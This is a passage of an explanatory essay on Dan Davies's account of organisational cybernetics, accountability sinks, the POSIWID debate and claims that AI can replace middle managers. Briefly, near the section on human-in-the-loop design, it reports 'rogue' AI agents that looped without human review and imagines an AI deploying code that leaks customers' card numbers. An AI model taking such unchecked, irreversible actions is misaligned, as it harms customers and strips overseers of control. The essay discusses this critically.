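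This is a reasonable account, but it is much easier to give in hindsight. Somebody is always predicting a crash, and a central bank that acted on every prediction would do a lot of damage in good years. The model draws attention to the link between the people who study the future and those who manage current operations, but it provides no rule for identifying which warnings were right in 2006. Davies's diagnosis also does not rule out a simpler explanation, that some policymakers understood the warnings and did not want to spoil a boom.

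### Accountability sinks

Nobody could ignore the collapse of Lehman Brothers, but most people harmed by an organisation cannot make themselves heard. Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that stops complaints from reaching anyone who can change the decision. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes him as saying that, for a sink to function, "it has to break a link", so that feedback from the person affected does not change how the system operates.

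The same page gives the example of an executive who cuts a hotel company's cleaning staff to improve the balance sheet. A guest later arrives to find that her room isn't ready. The clerk can offer her a voucher but not a room, and she can't reach the executive. In Beer's terms, System 3 made the decision and the consequences appeared in System 1, but no audit or alarm channel connected the two, so the executive saw the savings but not the effect on the guest.

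The case of KLM's squirrels has the same structure. *Accountability sinks*, on 250bpm, reproduces Davies's account, in which nobody could correct the paperwork, forward the animals to the customer in Athens or send them back to Beijing. The rule evidently covered missing papers, but staff had no effective way to report that following it would be absurd. Public outcry eventually provided that feedback, after the squirrels had been killed.

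Nehrlich argues that accountability sinks are also useful. Managers cannot absorb every detail, so they set a standard response that staff can use without asking. The response becomes a problem when it no longer makes sense and no one can get it changed. On this view, a refund policy is an accountability sink only when it lacks a working appeals process. The largest sink in Davies's book is the market. Investors attribute decisions to managers, who say the market required those decisions.

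Davies concludes that the broken feedback link is what people find intolerable, and that they are much less angry "when they feel like they're being listened to". But people can feel listened to without having any effect. If a company hired kind, patient staff to take complaints and then changed nothing, its customers might well be calmer, but it would still have an accountability sink by Davies's own definition.

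### Where computers fit

Each of Beer's functions is a job that a person or a machine could in principle do. Schwaninger and Scheef list information systems under System 2, next to schedules and operating plans. In Chile, Cybersyn's software operated on the channel between factories and their managers.

Davies's remarks about LLMs also concern the channels. In Back of Mind he considers using them as "translator and transducer" as well as for attenuation and amplification. Beer borrowed the word "transduction" from the biology of the eye. A receiver takes in only the part of a signal it already has a structure to receive, much as some animals cannot see colours. Davies says he isn't yet sure what this adds to the ordinary idea of something being lost in translation. He does not assign AI to any of the five functions in these remarks. In *The Unaccountability Machine with Dan Davies*, from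 the consultancy BCG's think tank, the BCG Henderson Institute, he worries that people will waste AI's potential for summarising information and expanding instructions, and "use it to send more emails".

The book gives one reason to be cautious about expanding AI's role. Davies calls explainability "practically a contradiction in terms" for a system that people also want to regard as intelligent. If he is right, an organisation that handed System 3 to an AI could not rely on the AI's explanations of its decisions and would need a strong audit channel to check what happened in operations.

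### What Beer meant by purpose

Beer's best-known maxim is that the purpose of a system is what it does. Bill Livingstone coined the acronym POSIWID after hearing Beer use the phrase in a 1986 speech in Orlando, because he found it too long to keep repeating. According to the POSIWID blog, he later gave Beer a pen engraved with the acronym, and Beer "sort of chuckled".

Beer argued that a good observer works out a system's purpose from its actions and their results, and that there is no point in claiming that its purpose is to do "what it consistently fails to do" (quoted in Harish 2022, *A Constructivist’s View of POSIWID*). In a 2001 speech in Valladolid, quoted in squishy.computer's *POSIWID*, he called the maxim a "bald fact" and considered it a better starting point for understanding than moral judgement or assumptions about good intentions. An observer of Davies's overloaded planning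 office would record that it permits and refuses buildings, even if its stated mission is to shape the town, and would then have to find out why.

Davies also treats POSIWID as part of the model. System 5 decides how to balance present needs against a changing environment, and over time those decisions determine what the organisation does. He therefore rejects the idea that POSIWID is "just a glib piece of cynicism".

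In his 1989 paper, Beer wrote that the purposes observers attribute to a system are "probably idiosyncratic". He said that the greatest confusion of his professional life concerned the purpose of a health system, because there were as many answers as there were interests involved.

### The cancer hospital

In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim with counterexamples. If the purpose of a system is what it does, he argued, then the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. Alexander calls these claims "obviously false" because the hospital tries to cure as many people as possible but cancer is hard to cure, and the emissions are a side effect of moving people around. He adds that the Ukrainian and Russian armies are both trying to win their war, but they cannot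 both succeed.

Alexander mainly objects to how people use the phrase. When he searched for it on social media, nearly all the specific examples came from people who took a system's worst effect and declared that somebody must have intended it. Named writers do this too. Dash (2024) writes that when innocent people who can't afford bail end up in deadly jail conditions, the system is working correctly and "doing the thing it is designed to do".

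Two replies defend the maxim. In one, Nelhage thinks people use it in two ways. Engineers use it descriptively, as a reminder to check what a component does instead of relying on what its designer believes it does. In politics, people see a harm persist and use the maxim to infer that those in charge want it. Nelhage considers the descriptive advice useful, though close to a truism, and the inference about motives a rough guide that needs other evidence.

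In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*, Aashish Reddy argues that individuals have goals and systems have purposes. Founders, leaders and staff often have conflicting goals, so it is unclear whose should count. He thinks the maxim works when an organisation's structure and incentives produce the result and a different structure would produce another, as in a civil service that rewards caution. It fails when the difficulty of the task limits the result, as in the cancer hospital. This distinction is sensible, but to know which case applies, an analyst has to study the structure and the task, which is most of the work the maxim was meant to save.

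The cybernetic idea of purpose fits the hospital better than the slogan does. Reddy points to the thermostat, whose purpose is apparent from how it responds when the temperature moves away from the target. If a new drug allowed the hospital to cure 80% of its patients, the hospital would adopt it and would not try to bring the cure rate back down to two-thirds. Someone who watched how the hospital responded to changes, without seeing its mission statement, would conclude that it was trying to cure people.

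This defence means giving up Beer's remark about consistent failure. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander cites Iran's intelligence service, which keeps failing to stop Israeli infiltration of the country's nuclear programme. Anyone who assumes that its purpose is to stop infiltration will correctly expect it to question staff and intercept messages. A system can consistently fail at something and still organise all its behaviour around it. Alexander accepts that treating organisations as black boxes may suit cyberneticians, but he thinks it is a poor rule for everyone else, who can also consider what leaders say and who lobbied them.

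Davies needs only the descriptive reading for his argument. His central claim is that organisations do things that nobody in them intended, and inferring hidden intent would contradict it. One passage in his book, about misconduct in banks, complicates this. He writes that all the top executives had to do was "set unrealistic profitability targets" and spend too little on lawyers and compliance. Some executives may have known what would follow and others may not have. An investigator could not tell them apart using POSIWID and would need their emails or testimony. Davies does not appear to have answered Alexander. His comment about glib cynicism predates the dispute by a year and does not address the hospital.

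### Testing the model

Beer accepted that a model can't be proved and should be judged by whether evidence could refute it. But he also made his own model hard to refute. He answered the objection that any existing organisation must be viable by saying that it might not survive much longer, or that it might exist without being effective, like a university. An organisation that survives for decades without a function the model requires can then count as barely viable instead of as a counterexample.

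Most of the published evidence consists of case studies by people who used the model and liked it. Schwaninger and Scheef knew of no published report of an unsuccessful application, but that probably reflects what consultants choose to publish more than how well the model works. For a broader test, they surveyed managers at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, and received 349 completed questionnaires, of which 261 were usable. Forty questions measured how well developed each of the five functions was. The researchers had no direct measure of viability, so they used organisational culture instead, which managers rated on scales such as open to closed and modest to arrogant.

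Firms with stronger Systems 1, 2, 4 and 5 had better culture scores. System 3 did not fit this pattern. Its association with culture was slightly negative overall, and more clearly so in firms with fewer than 50 people. Uneven development of the functions made no significant difference, although the theory treats imbalance as a danger. Schwaninger and Scheef conclude that the data corroborate the model. They suggest that companies now carry out System 3's work through teams and other new structures that the study's questions did not pick up. This may be true, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

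The survey only weakly supports Beer's claim. The same managers rated both their firm's functions and its culture, so managers who thought well of their firm could have rated both highly, which could produce the correlation on its own. The sample also contained no firms that had already failed, and a test of survival needs those most. In 212 of the organisations, no function scored above 3 on a five-point scale, although the firms in the sample were 53 years old on average. This doesn't refute the model, because a low score doesn't mean that a function is absent, but it is awkward for a theory of what organisations need to survive. Schwaninger and Scheef describe an earlier dissertation by Frost that tested survival more directly. It found a strong correlation between the five functions and the long-term existence of groups that shared expertise within Siemens.

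Other critics object to the model's values. According to Schwaninger and Scheef, Ulrich argued in 1983 that its cybernetic logic dominates people and leaves them powerless. The usual defence, for which they cite Jackson, is that recursion spreads management and control throughout the organisation instead of concentrating them at the top. Beer was less reassuring when he answered a similar complaint. He wrote that people who find a system oppressive should "by all means get out", and that their departure will make no difference to it unless they are hard to replace. Prisoners and benefit claimants often can't leave. Beer also traced the model back to an army unit he had run in the 1940s, whose soldiers kept discipline through violence in the barrack room. He thought the unit worked remarkably well as a whole. An organisation could therefore be viable, with all five functions in place, and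 still be cruel.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi doubted the whole field. In *Cybernetics* (1996), a notebook page he has kept updating, he wrote that cybernetics had produced good science but had dissolved into other disciplines. He argued that what animals, machines and societies have in common is mostly very general, such as the need for feedback and a channel to carry information, and that specialists already knew it. In August 2021 he called this "a little harsh", because he no longer believed that people used the idea of an effective feedback channel wherever it would help. He now recommends Davies's book. His change of mind supports Davies on feedback but does not extend to the five functions, and *Brain of the Firm* is still on his list of books to read.

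## What AI can and cannot take over from managers

Davies thinks most managers want AI to do existing work more cheaply, such as customer service or junior analysts' jobs, and to leave their own work alone. He illustrates this with Beer's joke about hiring geniuses to memorise the phone book, though he admits his version is "very much apocryphal". In September 2025, he asked in Back of Mind which management tasks AI could take over.

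Davies thought that finding out what AI can and cannot take over from managers might show what management consists of. People used to believe that memorising long texts was an important part of being a poet, and accurate addition an important part of being a mathematician. As technology improved, they understood better what poets and mathematicians were for. Davies hoped AI would similarly separate the essential parts of management from the chores that managers do because nobody else will.

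### The ladder of discomfort

Davies listed five tasks, in the order in which he expected managers to grow more uncomfortable about giving them to an LLM:

1. Draw up a marketing strategy to raise market share by 10%. Davies was fairly sure that many managers already did this, at least for a first draft.
2. Decide whom to hire, first for hourly-paid jobs, then for junior and senior management. Firms already did this for very junior posts, and he thought they might get surprisingly far up before anyone objected.
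3. Negotiate with suppliers without supervision. Davies did not think the AI agents of 2025 were up to this, and he expected many managers to refuse even if they were.
4. Replace the organisation chart by assigning people to teams according to their abilities, their compatibility and the urgency of the work.
5. Decide who reads each email. The writer types a message and presses send, and the LLM chooses the recipients, the priority and who finds out who else received it.

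Davies guessed that almost nobody would accept the fifth step, even though he told readers to imagine an LLM far better than any that exists. He wrote that this teaches us "something about the essence of management", but did not say what. He probably meant that managers see their job as deciding who knows what and who works with whom. In the first three steps they hand over tasks, while in the last two they hand over the organisation's channels of communication.

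Managers might refuse because controlling information gives them power. They could also have a better reason, since an employee who reports her boss's misconduct needs to be certain that the boss won't get a copy, and she may not want to leave that to any intermediary, however clever. Davies relied on a gut feeling and had no survey to tell these motives apart.

### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

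Ashby's 1956 paper *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* described a machine that would help people with problems too complex for the human brain. TIME's *Science* column reported his comparison with a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies its driver's muscle power. It also quoted his remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". Random letters will eventually spell out an excellent budget for next year, but also a vast number of terrible ones, so the difficulty lies in selecting a good answer rather than producing one.

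In an intelligence amplifier, a machine generates candidate solutions and a selector rejects them until an acceptable one appears. Davies calls this "regulation by veto". Ashby's homeostat already worked this way. It rejected random settings until the current settled, so Ashby did not have to know the right setting in advance. By the same reasoning, people can build a machine that solves problems they could not solve themselves, as long as they can recognise a solution.

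Rejecting proposals one by one can be very slow. Suppose a manager must answer ten yes-or-no questions about a reorganisation, and only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers will work. If a machine proposes complete plans in random order and she can only accept or reject them, she will read about 512 on average. If she can judge each answer separately, she needs at most ten checks. A machine that makes sensible proposals also saves her time. If it shortlists four plans, including the right one, she reads at most four.

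Davies thinks everything people call AI should aim to organise the available data so that a human decision-maker sees the candidates she is most likely to accept and wastes as little time as possible on the rest. He therefore agrees with Henry Farrell and his co-authors that LLMs are a social technology. In Davies's version of the idea, they continue a line of older techniques for saving decision-makers' time. A table of statistics is one of these, because somebody collected and arranged the figures for a purpose.

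In *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, Davies infers from Ashby's argument, which Richard O'Rourke brought to his attention, that everything depends on how good the selector is. Davies believes that people are exceptionally good selectors. He calls the brain a "really, really powerful wrongness detection engine" that evolution has optimised over millennia, with specialised parts for noticing things like asymmetry and cheating. If he is right, human judgement is the scarce part of the system, and better generators make it more valuable.

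The shortlist example complicates this conclusion. Choosing one plan from 1,024 takes ten bits of selection, in Ashby's terms. A machine that narrows the choice to four has done eight bits and left the manager two. Her two bits may well be the hardest, and the firm could choose a disastrous plan without them. But a good LLM does some of the selecting as well as the generating, so people have less to do as its proposals improve.

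### Who decides when the work is finished

Davies also argues that there is always a human in the loop, because every automated workflow has to end and somebody then has to decide whether it succeeded or failed. Designers can still choose where to place that person and how often to consult her.

Davies makes an exception for mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, so a workflow for proving theorems could finish with only trivial human approval, if any, though somebody might still need to confirm that it proved the intended theorem. Few management decisions can be checked in a similar way. Davies takes the exception as a sign of how unusual theorem proving is, and warns that progress there may not carry over to other fields.

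The principle protects fewer jobs than it might appear to. One of Davies's readers helps choose which infrastructure projects his organisation will build. He runs a scoring model and discusses the results with his boss, and the two of them give a ranked list to the executive director, who makes the final decision. As the reader points out, a capable enough AI could do everything before that last step, and the director might not notice. There would still be a human in the loop, but the reader and his boss would no longer have a part in the decision.

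A second reader, who works in software, objected that the human may come in too late. In his field, "human in the loop" means that a person must approve an action before the system does something harmful or irreversible. If an AI tool writes a program and puts it straight into use, its owner may only judge the work a failure after the program has published every customer's credit card number.

Davies (2026) moved closer to this position on 16 September, in *a bad tool always blames the workman*. He compares an AI agent to an office macro, a recorded series of commands that a computer repeats automatically. His imaginary macro emails a friend to ask for some code, runs whatever comes back, and emails again with the results if the code fails. He argues that if a chatbot replaces the friend, the macro does what an agent does. He thinks the "rogue" agents in recent incidents repeated this cycle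 too many times without returning to anyone who understood the context. AI companies want to solve the problem by building models that don't go rogue, which Davies likens to telling the IT department that he will find friends who are not practical jokers.

More frequent checks would use up the human attention that the amplifier is supposed to save. A sensible compromise would let an agent revise a draft any number of times but require approval before it sends money or deletes records. Somebody would still have to work out in advance which actions are irreversible, which is not always obvious in a large organisation.

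### Companies without middle managers

Some executives want to go much further up Davies's ladder. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey's payments company, Block, laid off about 4,000 people, or 40% of its workforce. *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026) reports that on 31 March Dorsey published his plan, written with a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, for what should replace the old structure.

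Dorsey and Botha, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, trace hierarchy back to the Roman army, which grouped soldiers into units of 8, 80, 480 and about 5,000. They argue the army did this because one leader can manage only three to eight people. Smaller teams require more layers of command, and each layer slows information down. Companies have had to accept this trade-off because only people could pass the information along, but Dorsey and Botha believe AI can now do this too.

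Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, plans, code and problems leave written records. An AI would use these to maintain a "world model" of the company, where each employee could see what others are building and where work is stuck. A second model would track customers through their payments. If it predicted that a restaurant would soon run short of cash in a slow season, the system would put together a short-term loan and offer it before the owner went looking for one. If the system couldn't put together an offer because Block lacked some capability, Block would learn what to build next.

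Employees would have one of three roles. Specialists would build and run the system, "directly responsible individuals" would own a particular problem, perhaps for 90 days, and "player-coaches" would do technical work and help colleagues develop. People would still make ethical decisions and handle novel or high-stakes situations. Dorsey and Botha see "no need for a permanent middle management layer".

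Some of the old work seems to survive under these new titles. A directly responsible individual may take resources from several teams, and if two such individuals want the same engineers, somebody has to choose between them. Beer's model assigns that choice to System 3, but the essay doesn't explain who would make it. Dorsey and Botha call money "the most honest signal in the world". A payment shows that a customer bought something, but not whether she was satisfied or had any alternative. A company that relied on payments would need a separate channel for complaints, or it would create an accountability sink.

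Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, made a narrower argument after cutting about 20% of his staff in May 2026. In *How I Choose Which Cloudflare Employees to Replace With AI*, Prince (2026) divided employees into builders, sellers and measurers. Farrell's reply, *AI Isn't Management. Try Explaining That to Matthew Prince*, quotes his list of measurers, which includes middle managers and people in finance, legal, compliance and internal audit. Prince thinks that builders and sellers are safe but that AI can now measure an organisation more precisely and objectively than the best employees could. The inclusion of auditors is worrying because a firm that gives management work to an AI has a greater need for people who independently check what is happening.

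The layoffs are poor evidence that AI can do these jobs. *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce* (Angelo, 2026) reports suspicions of "AI-washing", in which a company blames AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway. The investor Marc Andreessen said many large companies were overstaffed by 75% and now had a "silver bullet excuse". The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Prince says builders and sellers are safe* points to Cloudflare's operating loss, shrinking margins and high infrastructure costs, which suggest the layoffs were part of an ordinary efficiency programme after years of heavy hiring.

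### Why an LLM might lose its nerve

Davies replied to both men in *stochastic collywobbles*, which he published by the end of May 2026. He did them "the courtesy of taking them seriously" and assumed they meant to replace managers rather than help each manager supervise more people.

Davies argues that running a business is harder than trading shares. Some people beat the market, so a neural network such as the human brain can do it, but most people can't, including most professionals. He concludes that beating the market requires at least artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks, and that managing an organisation may require more. An executive who says that current AI can replace a fifth of his managers is therefore either wrong or admitting that his business is simple, uncompetitive and overstaffed.

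The comparison sets too high a standard. As one reader pointed out, a middle manager doesn't run the whole business, and a replacement only has to match the person who held the job. Most professional stock-pickers fail to beat the market and keep their jobs anyway. Index funds, which buy the whole market, took a great deal of business from them by charging less.

Davies has a better argument about how LLMs learn. An investor can fail by stubbornly holding a losing share, or by losing their nerve and selling a good one after a small fall. The two situations look alike when the investor has to decide. Traders tell each other to cut their losses, but also to let their winners run and ignore short-term movements, so the skill lies in knowing which rule applies.

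Some computer systems beat the market, but they learned directly from market data and succeed partly because they don't reason like people. An LLM learns from what people have written, so Davies expects it to imitate the way human analysts lose their nerve or double down. Correcting this would mean assembling a huge collection of trades, labeling each as good or bad along with the reasoning behind it, and keeping the collection up to date, which would be harder than training a system on prices.

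Management has no equivalent of prices. What works in one firm may fail in another, and nobody has a large set of reliably labelled decisions. Davies concludes that an AI manager would have to learn from past human decisions and would probably repeat human mistakes. When a reader suggested using business-school case studies, Davies replied that these are written to make a specific point, so the model would learn simple lessons and miss the complexity of a real firm.

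Developers now also train LLMs by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, so an LLM need not only imitate its sources. But somebody has to score the results. A reorganisation may take years to show its effects, and nobody can observe how the firm would have done without it. Davies's point about missing labels therefore applies to reinforcement learning too.

It is also a problem for his own account of the amplifier. If nobody can label management decisions as good or bad, the human selector can't do so reliably either. People may still spot that a plan will enrage an important customer, even when they can't identify the best plan. That ability would make a veto useful, but it is much weaker than the ability to recognise a solution.

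Another reader asked why a business wouldn't buy a machine that made human mistakes if it cost less than a human. He suspected that its mistakes would be different, and perhaps more expensive, because firms have no arrangements for containing bizarre errors. Davies answered that the machine would be less adaptable than a person and would cost more once the firm had paid for training data. A third reader calculated that if a model costs $1 billion to train, lasts five years and fills 20,000 positions, training comes to $10,000 per position per year. Even with another $40,000 for running and updating it, the total is lower than many graduates' starting salaries.

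Davies objected that hardly any company employs 20,000 middle managers, so competitors would have to share a model. This objection is weak because firms already rent the same general-purpose LLMs from a few suppliers. A lower price would do less to address his other worry, that a firm loses different points of view when it replaces five people with one.

### Testing Davies's bet

In *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, Davies says he is prepared to bet that management problems in large organisations will stay intractable, although AI will greatly improve many other kinds of work. He gives two reasons but sets no date or test for the bet.

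One reason was that developers had nearly exhausted the gains from running more electricity through expensive chips, and would need another leap as fundamental as the invention of neural networks. He gave no figures for this. His argument also depends on better algorithms coming only in rare leaps, but many small improvements could add up to as much.

Davies's other reason was that the brain detects errors far better than any program. He expects this advantage to grow with the number of variables in a problem, and management problems have a great many. But the managers Wiles and colleagues tested did badly at finding planted errors, even in the kind of document they reviewed in their own jobs. One of Davies's readers recalled a study in which experienced markers gave the same essay different grades when it appeared at different points in the pile. The reader added that computers had done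 better than this on technical measures long before LLMs. Marking essays is much narrower than running a department, so this doesn't settle the bet, but it suggests that human judgement is less dependable than Davies's description of the brain implies.

An Anthropic study that Angelo cites found AI theoretically capable of most tasks in finance, legal and management roles. It found the same for engineers and sales representatives, which gives little support to Prince's view that builders and sellers are safer. A count of tasks is also a poor measure of the judgement that connects them, since an AI that could write all of a manager's reports might still choose the wrong one to act on.

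Another reader argued that middle management is mostly about human relations. Managers have to persuade both their superiors and their staff, most good ones do it by building strong relationships, and many people may resist taking instructions from an AI, however capable. The reader offered this as a hunch, but if it is correct, Davies could win his bet for a reason unrelated to how well the brain detects errors.

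Companies that have removed their managers should provide the most direct test of what AI can take over. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that Dorsey said in August 2026 that Block was developing and shipping products faster with nearly half its staff gone. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, expects AI agents to appear on organisation charts. Dorsey set out to increase speed, so his report is some evidence that the reorganisation worked. But a company can ship the wrong products quickly, and the harm from losing people who used to notice problems may take longer than six months to appear.
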